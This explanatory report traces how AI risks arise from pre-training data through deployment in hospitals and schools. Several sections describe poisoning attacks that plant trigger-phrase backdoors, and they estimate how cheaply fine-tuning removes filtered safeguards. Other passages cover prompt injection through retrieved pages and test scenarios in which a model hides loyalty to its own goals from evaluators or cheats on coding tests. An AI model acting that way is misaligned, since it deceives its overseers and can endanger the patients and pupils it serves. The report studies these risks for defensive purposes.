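# Where AI risk arises: from pre-training data to use in hospitals and schools

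## What are the stages of an AI system's life, and what does it mean for a risk to arise at one?

The AI lifecycle is the series of stages an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes through: data collection, training, testing, release, installation, daily use and updating. Different organisations control different stages. One company may train a model, a software vendor may build it into a product, and a hospital or school may provide that product to clinicians, patients, teachers and pupils. A fault introduced at an early stage can stay hidden until a later one. Researchers, regulators and the institutions themselves therefore try to identify the stage at which a risk arises, to understand it and decide who should deal with it.

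Hospitals and schools mostly use two kinds of AI system, which learn from different data. General language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn first from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, and can then do many jobs, such as drafting a discharge letter or explaining fractions. Prediction tools do one job, such as estimating the chance that a patient will deteriorate or that a pupil will drop out. Their makers usually train them directly on an institution's records, such as a hospital's laboratory results and diagnoses or a school's attendance and grades. A language model can therefore learn a false claim from a website, while a prediction tool is more likely to reflect gaps in the records and the habits of the institution that kept them.

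### The stages and who controls them

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned expert review, divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages. The list below has separate entries for testing and use because much of what goes wrong with AI in hospitals and schools depends on how it is tested and used.

**Data collection.** The developer, the organisation that trains the model, gathers text and images, removes duplicates and filters out some harmful material. It decides what to keep, but other people made nearly all of it for other purposes.

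In **pre-training**, training software runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors in predicting the text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer controls this stage, but sometimes rents the machines.

**Post-training.** The developer turns the resulting "base model" into an assistant. It trains the model further on chosen examples, then rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on people's preferences or checkable answers. Another firm may then train a general model further, for instance on radiological images.

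**Testing.** Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. A hospital or school can also test a product on its own cases before buying it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

At **release**, the developer either runs the model on its own computers and sells access, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can alter or withdraw a model it hosts, but once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, and whoever has a copy controls it.

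**Integration** connects the model to an institution's records, software, staff and routines. The developer or a vendor often starts this work. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, content processing and web access to a model such as GPT-5. The deployer (the hospital or school that uses the system) then decides which records the software can read, who sees the output, and whether it appears as a suggestion or as a default.

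**Use.** Clinicians, patients, teachers and pupils decide what to ask the system and what to do with its answer. The developer may see the conversation but will rarely learn what happened to the patient.

**Monitoring and updating.** Developers collect feedback and correct problems without repeating pre-training, either by training the model further or by linking it to databases of recent facts. Deployers are better placed than developers to see outcomes. The developer usually decides when to update a hosted model, so a hospital can end up using a different version from the one it tested.

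A prediction tool goes through fewer stages, which involve different decisions. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe the usual steps. A team picks a target population, samples people from it, and chooses which facts about them to use as inputs and which recorded outcome to predict. It then splits the data. With 1,000 people, it might use 600 to train the model, 100 to compare versions of it and 300 for a final test. Lastly, someone chooses the threshold at which a probability triggers an alert. This choice is easy to overlook, but a lower threshold catches more true cases and raises more false alarms, even though the model stays the same. A hospital that builds its own tool controls all these steps, while one that buys a tool may control only the threshold or none of them.

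### Hazard, risk and harm

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. An out-of-date drug dose stored in a model's weights is a hazard even if nobody ever asks about that drug. Harm is the injury or loss itself, including the loss of an opportunity such as a place on a course. Suresh and Guttag also count representational harm, in which a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group without withholding anything from anyone. Risk combines the chance that a hazard leads to harm with how bad the harm would be.

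Hazard and risk need separate terms because the same hazard can pose different risks in different settings. Two hospitals may install the same model, which contains an outdated drug dose for one condition. If one hospital never treats that condition, it has the hazard but almost none of the risk.

### Four questions inside one

"Where does the risk arise?" can mean at least four things:

1. Where did the hazard enter?
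2. Where did it first become visible?
3. Where did harm occur?
4. Where could someone most easily have removed the hazard?

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. An old web page recommends a daily drug dose that later guidance halved. A developer collects the page with billions of others to train a model, which learns the old dose. Before release, the developer gives the model an exam-style medical test. The model scores well because the questions are about diagnosis and none covers this drug. A hospital then installs the model as an assistant. A hurried clinician asks it for the dose and prescribes the old figure it gives, and the patient falls ill.

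The hazard entered at data collection, and pre-training encoded it in the model's weights. But if the guidance changed after the developer copied the page, the page was correct when it was collected, and the fault looks more like a failure to update.

The error first became visible in use, when the wrong dose appeared on the screen. The clinician saw the dose and accepted it without noticing the error. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A pharmacist reviewing the chart the next morning might be the first person to recognise the error. A better test could have exposed it months earlier.

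Harm also occurred in use, to a patient of a hospital that had no part in the training.

The last question calls for judgement. The developer could have removed the hazard at its origin only by spotting one outdated page among billions. A longer test would have helped only if it covered this drug. Reminding clinicians to check relies on people who are short of time. But the hospital probably keeps a current list of approved drugs and doses. If it had linked the assistant to that list, or set its prescribing software to reject doses outside the listed range, it would have stopped this error and most others like it. Integration therefore seems the best stage for blocking the hazard, though not for removing it, because the old dose would remain in the model's weights. If a patient asked the same question at home, without such a list, the developer would have the best chance of preventing the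 error, for example by training the model to look doses up.

Some invented numbers show how the stages combine. Suppose the hospital's clinicians ask about the drug 200 times a year, the model gives the old dose in a fifth of its answers, clinicians accept half of those, and one accepted dose in ten injures a patient. The expected toll is

200 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2 injuries a year.

A dosing check that stops 90% of wrong prescriptions brings this down to 0.2 without changing the model. Retraining the model to cut the rate of stale answers from 20% to 2% has the same effect. Because the factors multiply, no single factor is the source of the risk, and singling one out is even harder in real cases with many joint causes.

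### An early map: Suresh and Guttag's sources of harm

Harini Suresh and John Guttag, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote one of the early accounts of how risks arise at different stages of an AI system's life. They objected to the habit of blaming every unfair result on "biased data". They argued that the phrase treats data as "a static artifact divorced from the process that produced it" and hides faults that have nothing to do with data.

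Their opening example contrasts two models that both perform worse for women. A medical researcher trains a model on a hospital's past patients to detect heart attacks, and finds that it misses more cases in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague trains a model to pick laboratory technicians from their CVs, using ratings that people had given to earlier candidates. He also adds data on more women, but his model does not improve. The extra data helped the medical model because its original data included too few women. The hiring model's problem was a bad proxy label, which is a recorded quantity that a model learns to predict in place of the thing that matters. The ratings stood in for ability but were skewed, so adding more of them could not help.

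The framework first appeared in Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), with six sources of harm. The 2021 revision added a seventh, "learning bias".

| Source of harm | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data carry over a harmful pattern in the world | Word statistics that tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
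| Representation bias | The training sample has too few of some people the model will serve | Pregnant patients, perhaps 5% of a dataset of adults aged 18 to 40 |
| Measurement bias | A recorded quantity is a poor stand-in, or a worse one for some groups | Grade average standing in for "successful student" |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same input means different things | A blood-sugar measure whose levels differ by ethnicity and sex |
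| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens gaps in performance | Compressing a model so that it keeps common patterns and loses rare ones |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or scores do not reflect the people the model will serve | Face-analysis benchmarks with 7.4% and 4.4% dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for a task, or in a way, that its design did not anticipate | Scores for the chance of reoffending that courts use to set sentence length |

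Suresh and Guttag also write the process as a chain of functions, which makes it clearer why a remedy at the wrong stage fails. Let *X* be the true characteristics of people and *Y* the true outcome of interest. A sampling step *s* selects the people who end up in the dataset. Two measurement steps, *r* and *t*, turn *X* and *Y* into what someone actually recorded, *X′* and *Y′*. Training then produces a function *f* from *X′* to *Y′*, when the ideal would run from *X* to *Y*. An evaluation step *k* scores *f* on test data. Finally a step *h* takes the model, a new case *x* and any outside information *z*, and yields a real decision *d*:

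*h*(*f*, *x*, *z*) = *d*.

Collecting more data changes only *s*. That was enough to fix the heart-attack model, whose fault was in *s*, but it didn't help the hiring model because the fault there was in *t*. Deployment bias arises in *h*, which institutions and their staff largely determine, so the paper treats it as hard for the developer to fix. In the dosing case, the hospital's drug list is a part of *z* that nobody had supplied.

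The scheme fits prediction tools better than language models. It assumes that a team chooses one outcome to predict for one purpose, but web text has no such outcome and a general model serves thousands of purposes. The dosing case still fits the scheme, if a little loosely. The stale page resembles representation bias; one of the paper's examples is that data from Boston thirty years ago will not reflect the city today. The exam-style test and the hurried clinician are examples of evaluation bias and deployment bias, respectively. One injury can have all three labels because the categories are not mutually exclusive.

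### Counting risks before and after deployment

The framework sorts sources of harm but doesn't count them. The closest thing to a count comes from the AI Risk Repository, a public database run from MIT. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and had enough detail to classify 1,480 of them by cause. They placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. The other 25% spanned both periods or had no clear timing. Their earlier edition, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), later updated to cover 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks, had the same split.

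These figures describe which risks the frameworks discuss, not how much of the danger arises in each period. The database does not record how likely or severe each risk is, and it excludes frameworks confined to one sector, so lists written for medicine or education are missing. Slattery and colleagues add that a before-and-after division simplifies systems that developers release, retrain and release again.

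The category itself is also a problem, because it depends on whether a framework's author has in mind where a hazard entered or where it did harm. Toxic content can count as a risk before deployment if the author describes a model training on it, or as one after deployment if the author describes users seeing it, though the hazard may be the same. The dosing case could go into either column for the same reason.

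Reports of actual incidents are much more concentrated in the later stages. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview*, which sorts reports from the public AI Incident Database, classes only 2% as pre-deployment. This is weak evidence that early stages are safe, because reporting is voluntary and people mostly notice harm once a system is in use. The most common purpose among the systems involved is making deepfake videos, which has little to do with hospitals or schools. The reports are also sorted by a language model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check in which all eight models tried matched the experts' agreed answers on cause at least as well as the two experts had matched each other, but the check covered only ten incidents.

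Laws and policy documents show a similar pattern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative mapped a large collection of them onto lifecycle stages, again using a language model, and found that mentions of risk clustered at deployment and operation, with fewer at data collection. The Initiative calls this a "post-hoc framing" and suggests moving more attention to the data stage. That may well be right for some hazards, but a count of mentions can't show it. The outdated dose, for example, came from the data, but it was still easier to stop at the hospital's drug list.

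## What dangerous knowledge, false facts and bias does a model take from pre-training data?

The model in the invented case learned the outdated drug dose from a web page. Models can learn sound medicine, prejudice and knowledge useful for making weapons in the same way. Researchers can test what a given kind of text contributes by training one model with it and another without it, and they have done this for dangerous knowledge and false facts. Most of the evidence on demographic bias comes from finished models, so it is much harder to establish where that bias comes from.

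### How predicting text stores facts and errors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a document, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training software then computes a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0.69 if *p* was 0.5 and 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss on that text.

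Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true. Suppose 100 pages contain the words "the usual daily dose is". Ninety continue with the current dose, 10 mg, and ten with the old one, 20 mg. If the model gives 10 mg a probability of *q* and 20 mg the rest, its average loss at that point is

−(0.9 ln *q* + 0.1 ln(1 − *q*)),

which is lowest when *q* = 0.9. The best possible predictor therefore still gives the old dose a 10% chance. If old pages outnumber new ones, as they may for some time after guidance changes, the old dose becomes the likelier answer. Real models also take account of the surrounding words, so a question phrased like an old textbook might bring out the old figure more often.

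A model learns associations in the same way, including the link between "nurse" and women that Suresh and Guttag give as an example of historical bias. Post-training changes which answers a chatbot gives, but it still works by producing a probable response to the user's words, as *Assessing the Current Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains in a discussion of healthcare education. The paper also notes that developers have not disclosed the sources or quality of their data, so a hospital or school usually can't check what a model learned from.

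A developer can't read all of a model's pre-training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes typical collections as uncurated text scraped from the web, running to trillions of tokens. Even a research model may train on 550 billion tokens, and someone reading 300 a minute, day and night, would need almost 3,500 years to read them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that harmful material can enter training undetected at this scale. Developers have to rely on software to find it, and the software makes mistakes.

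### Dangerous knowledge: the Deep Ignorance experiment

Some true information is dangerous because it could help someone make a weapon. Developers usually deal with this by teaching the model to refuse certain requests during post-training. The knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who can download them can train the model further until it stops refusing. Before 2025, attackers could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

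In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing the relevant text before pre-training would work better. They used biology as their example and measured "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

The filter has two stages. Software first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training set, as about 92% of those in the main collection did. A small classifier then estimates whether each remaining document really concerns the unwanted topics. The keyword search takes very little computation, and because the classifier runs only on the flagged documents, it used only about 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

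The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. The models trained first on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion that included more specialised material. The stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The milder filter did the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. So a crude keyword search did most of the filtering, and the team chose to remove too much rather than too little.

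The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, WMDP-Bio, has four options per question, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest one scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version that never shows the model the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models retained less of the knowledge than the unfiltered one, but more than models treated with "circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics.

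Filtering caused no apparent loss of general ability in tests of reading comprehension, common sense, 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area, and school and college biology. The team left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap so much with the knowledge it was trying to remove. That is reasonable for the experiment, but a hospital would want to know how the model performs in those subjects, so these results are not enough to reassure an infectious-disease ward.

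#### How hard is the filtering to undo?

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back, training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as the models with post-training safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly restored the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but the filtered models did not regain it. A hospital or vendor that adapts a model to its own documents during integration could therefore remove a post-training safeguard without meaning to.

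The resistance is much less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run of further training costs about $50 in rented computing, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. Building the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000. Filtering therefore seems to protect a model mainly by forcing an attacker to find or write the missing material, and nobody has yet measured how hard that is for truly dangerous material.

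Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own version of the experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. So the filter mainly affected viral proteins, and its effect was larger in larger models. But further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and this cost about $80 even for the largest model.

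#### Information supplied in use

The main limit of filtering is that, even without further training, a model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is supplied to it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking interfered with the models' use of supplied text, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

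It is debatable how much this weakens the safeguard. The team points out that a person with a search tool could find the same page without a model. The questions were also meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so the test shows that filtered models can pick out a stated answer, but not that they can do difficult work with unfamiliar material. The limit could even be useful for a hosted model, since a developer could filter the public model and give only trusted users, such as a hospital's virologists, access to a database of the missing literature.

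### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Short passages can affect what a model learns. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

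Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered text, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show truly dangerous abilities. A classifier labels each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stay in the text, but the training software ignores the model's errors in predicting them. In the other, the software ignores those errors too, but it also replaces the tokens with a placeholder.

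Replacing medical tokens in the training data made the largest model only about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering out whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams, with little or no loss in other subjects, though token filtering slightly weakened performance in biology. When asked open-ended health questions, the filtered models produced statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

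Removing medical knowledge from pre-training data can make a model easier to train to refuse medical questions, even though one might expect it to be worse at recognising them. After the same refusal training, the model with replaced tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

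Token filtering was also harder to reverse. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore the model with replaced tokens as to restore one treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after pre-training. Reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as reversing unlearning, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two teams studied different subjects and model sizes and compared filtering with different methods, so their figures don't contradict each other, but they suggest that how well document filtering lasts depends a good deal on such details.

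Filtering could go wrong in several ways at larger scale. The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time, and when Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors, even small increases noticeably weakened filtering. A stricter threshold compensates for a poor classifier but reduces the model's general ability somewhat. They also note that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. In their experiments, filtering was more effective in bigger models, but the largest had 1.8 billion parameters.

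Because the experiment used medicine as the stand-in, its result also matters for hospitals. It shows that a developer can cheaply remove most of a model's medical competence. A filter aimed at pathogens could remove some of that competence by accident, and hospital staff would not see it happen. They would be using a model that gives fluent but wrong answers about certain infections.

Developers' actual filtering is often less ambitious. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data before pre-training, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Bengio and colleagues judge filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, but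 warn about its cost, its errors and the damage it can do to the rest of the data. They also say it seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it won't remove learned tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts.

### False facts: medical misinformation in training data

Filtering by topic does not help with false facts, because a page that gives the wrong dose of a drug looks much like a page that gives the right one. Most of these errors get into training data by accident, but researchers have mainly studied data poisoning, in which someone adds harmful text on purpose, because an experimenter can control exactly how much false text a model sees.

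Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, inserted false medical information into a popular training dataset and examined the resulting models. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that making 0.001% of the training data false raised harmful completions by 4.8% on prompts designed to elicit them. The models' scores on standard tests did not change.

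A test could miss the damage. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, three of them on the affected subject. A model that gets all three wrong loses 0.3 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models.

TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false text had not targeted. This would be surprising if a model only stored each false claim separately. One possible explanation is that the models also learned something more general about how medical text reads, which would be closer to a learned tendency than to a false fact.

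The researchers also built a defence that checks a model's answers instead of its training data. It compares medical statements in the answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. NYU Langone, the health system where the team's leader, Eric Oermann, is a neurosurgeon, reports that the defence caught 91.9% of harmful content in a simulation. Its precision was 81.3%, according to the review, so almost one warning in five was a false alarm. Because this kind of check doesn't depend on how an error got into the model, it could catch innocent mistakes as well as planted ones, provided that someone keeps the database up to date.

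#### How much false text does it take?

Alber and colleagues measured false text as a share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of bad pages an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Training on more text therefore doesn't make larger models safer, even though any given set of bad pages makes up less of it.

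The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the models a simple, easily measured fault, which was to write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They ran each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

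A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to produce the fault reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. This is probably because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. In smaller experiments with a different fault, where the model switched from English to German, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

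This is good evidence that a tiny fraction of a training set can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model false facts. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the data, so no other text teaches the model a different response to it, whereas many accurate pages contradict a false claim about a common drug. There may be few accurate pages about a rare disease, so a model would probably learn errors about it more easily, but the experiment did not test this.

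The study also did not test whether the fault would survive realistic post-training, and it found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the German-switching fault. Anthropic, the AI developer that took part in the work, limits the finding to simple, low-stakes faults. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text changes during training as well as with its size, so "near-constant" may not hold for every kind of poison or at every point in training.

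The best clue to how much of a model's pre-training bias post-training removes comes from Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference in models during pre-training and then gave them ordinary instruction training that contained nothing related to it. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million or more kept less than 15%. This is encouraging, but these models are very small by current standards, and a remaining 15% could still matter for a drug dose.

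#### A false disease in circulation

Chatbots have passed false medical claims on to the public. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two research reports about it, full of obvious jokes, including thanks to colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. By April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some scientists also cited the reports.

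The case shows how little it takes to get a false claim repeated, but it can't show that pre-training was responsible. A few months is a short time for new text to pass through data collection, pre-training and release, and a chatbot with web access could instead have found the reports when a user asked. If the claim came from a search, taking down the page or blocking the site removes it from later answers, but a claim in the model's weights remains after the page is gone.

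*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) warns that instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note can alter a model's behaviour when it retrieves them, and describes this risk as often more pressing than poisoned training data. A hospital that connects its assistant to good sources to correct outdated facts the model learned in training must therefore also control what those sources contain.

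### Bias: the same patient, described differently

Some false facts are about groups of people. *Same child, different risk* (2026), a study of how models explain childhood obesity, cites an earlier finding that four leading commercial models repeated debunked race-based medical claims. Such claims were once ordinary medical teaching, so old textbooks and articles are a plausible source. Bias can also affect a model's recommendations when its output contains no false statements, and detecting it then requires comparing recommendations across groups.

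In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases. They changed the description of the patient while keeping the clinical details of each case fixed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that each case had 32 versions. The models produced more than 1.7 million responses.

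The models' medical advice often changed with how the patient was described. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reports that the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation, even when the case gave no clinical reason. They offered patients labelled as high-income more advanced scans. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups, and the patterns appeared in all nine models.

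Neither clinical guidelines nor doctors' judgement supported the differences in advice, so bias is a better explanation for them than a legitimate reason, such as a condition being more common in some groups. Only the description changed, so it must have caused the differences. It is less clear how much this would affect real patients, because the cases were written summaries. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a press release about the study, says that the team planned to test simulated conversations and run hospital pilots.

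The test can't show that these patterns come from pre-training, because Omar and colleagues tested finished models, which had also been through post-training. Web text that links homelessness with mental illness, or wealth with better care, could produce the patterns. So could the preferences of the people who rated answers during post-training. The agreement among nine models fits the web-text explanation, because developers draw on much the same web, but it could also reflect their similar post-training methods.

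UCSF reports that adding an instruction to the prompt reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o. This is useful to a hospital, but it is little evidence of where the bias came from, since a prompt can suppress bias learned in either pre-training or later training.

Graf and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support for pre-training as a source. They planted their slant only in the pre-training text, and traces of it survived in the finished models. This shows that pre-training can create this general kind of preference, but not that it created the ones Omar and colleagues measured. A direct test would compare each model before and after post-training, or train two models on collections that differ only in how they portray a group, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. The second option is expensive, and stereotypes are so common in ordinary text that a filter could hardly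 remove them without removing much else.

The same method would work for testing how a model marks pupils' work. A school could submit one essay many times under different names, or with different notes about the pupil's family, and compare the marks. The results would be easier to interpret than the medical ones, because a patient's age or sex can properly affect a diagnosis, while a pupil's name should never affect a mark. But a gap in the marks still wouldn't show whether the bias came from web text, post-training or the vendor's marking instructions, and a school that buys a finished product can't separate these sources.

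## Can training data give a model harmful tendencies, and do they last?

A model can know how blackmail works without having the harmful tendency to use it, for example by threatening to reveal someone's affair to get its way. Accurate knowledge doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A hospital assistant may have learned the right drug dose and still agree with a senior doctor who suggests the wrong one.

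Researchers measure knowledge with questions that have right answers. To measure a tendency, they put the model in many situations where it could behave badly and count how often it does. They call such behaviour misaligned, meaning it goes against what the model's developers and users intend.

O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering pre-training data would do little to change a model's tendencies. Later experiments suggest that both pre-training and post-training data can change them, but how long the change lasts depends heavily on the training that follows.

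### An experiment with text about AI

The web contains a lot of text about AI systems that deceive or rebel, from science fiction to safety research. A chatbot answers by predicting what an AI assistant would plausibly say, so training on this text might make it behave worse. Researchers call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of it in *Alignment Pretraining*.

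They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained them in two phases of the same lengths as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The second, shorter phase is called midtraining. Only the text about AI differed:

- The unfiltered model trained on the text as it was.
- For the filtered model, a keyword blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data.
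- A third model trained on the unfiltered text plus documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the total.
- A fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents about AI systems that behave well under pressure.

Other language models wrote the added documents, almost 15 million in all, in the form of news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots.

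The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Other scenarios concern flattery, deception and the pursuit of power. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so that it could check whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. It asked every question in eight formats and reversed the order of the options in half of them, because small models can favour an option because of its position.

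The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. It includes two more models, for which the team added the negative documents only near the end of training.

| Text about AI | Before post-training: matched scenarios | Before: held-out scenarios | After post-training: matched scenarios | After: held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
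| Negative documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Negative documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Negative documents after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Positive documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Before post-training, filtering reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and by slightly more on the held-out scenarios. This drop is the most direct evidence that ordinary web text about AI makes a model behave worse. Adding negative documents throughout training raised the rate only to 51% and had no effect on the held-out scenarios. Adding positive documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out scenarios.

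Guessing would give a score of 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% are hard to interpret. A model with either score might have firm but mixed preferences, or it might hardly distinguish the two options. The 9% score shows a clear preference for good behaviour. The scores of 67% and 74% show a clear preference for bad behaviour, so the late additions are better evidence of a harmful tendency than the original negative model.

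The positive result may partly reflect how closely the documents matched the test, with about 2,800 documents for each matched scenario. When Tice and colleagues instead used fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the training worked much less well. A developer probably couldn't produce the same improvement just by adding stories about kind AIs.

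### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The team tested them with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) to be helpful, honest and harmless. Even after this training, the unfiltered model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with positive documents.

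After post-training, the model with negative documents throughout made the misaligned choice only 21% of the time. It did better than the unfiltered model, both here and on the held-out scenarios, which would not happen if bad examples simply produced bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model exposed to a lot of bad behaviour early may learn to represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. They also trained only one model of each kind, which took about 20,000 hours on a specialised chip, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

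Timing also seems to matter. The two models trained on the negative documents late in training had about a tenth as many of them, yet they did worse both before and after post-training. Their rates were 42% and 43%, well above the unfiltered model's 34%. A harmful tendency from training text can therefore survive ordinary post-training, at least in a small model and on this kind of test.

### Larger models and more demanding tests

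A choice between two written options is weak evidence of how a model would act with real tools over many steps. The post-training was also simpler than a leading developer's, and it left out reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in which training software rewards a model for reaching correct answers.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tested the idea again with both of these added. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training models about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the positive or the negative documents, followed by reasoning training. A third model was trained without the documents. On the original two-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most tests of ordinary chat, the models trained on positive and negative documents scored about the same, and both did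 at least as well as the third model. On tests that involved carrying out tasks, such as coding problems that could be passed only by cheating, the three models' average scores were indistinguishable.

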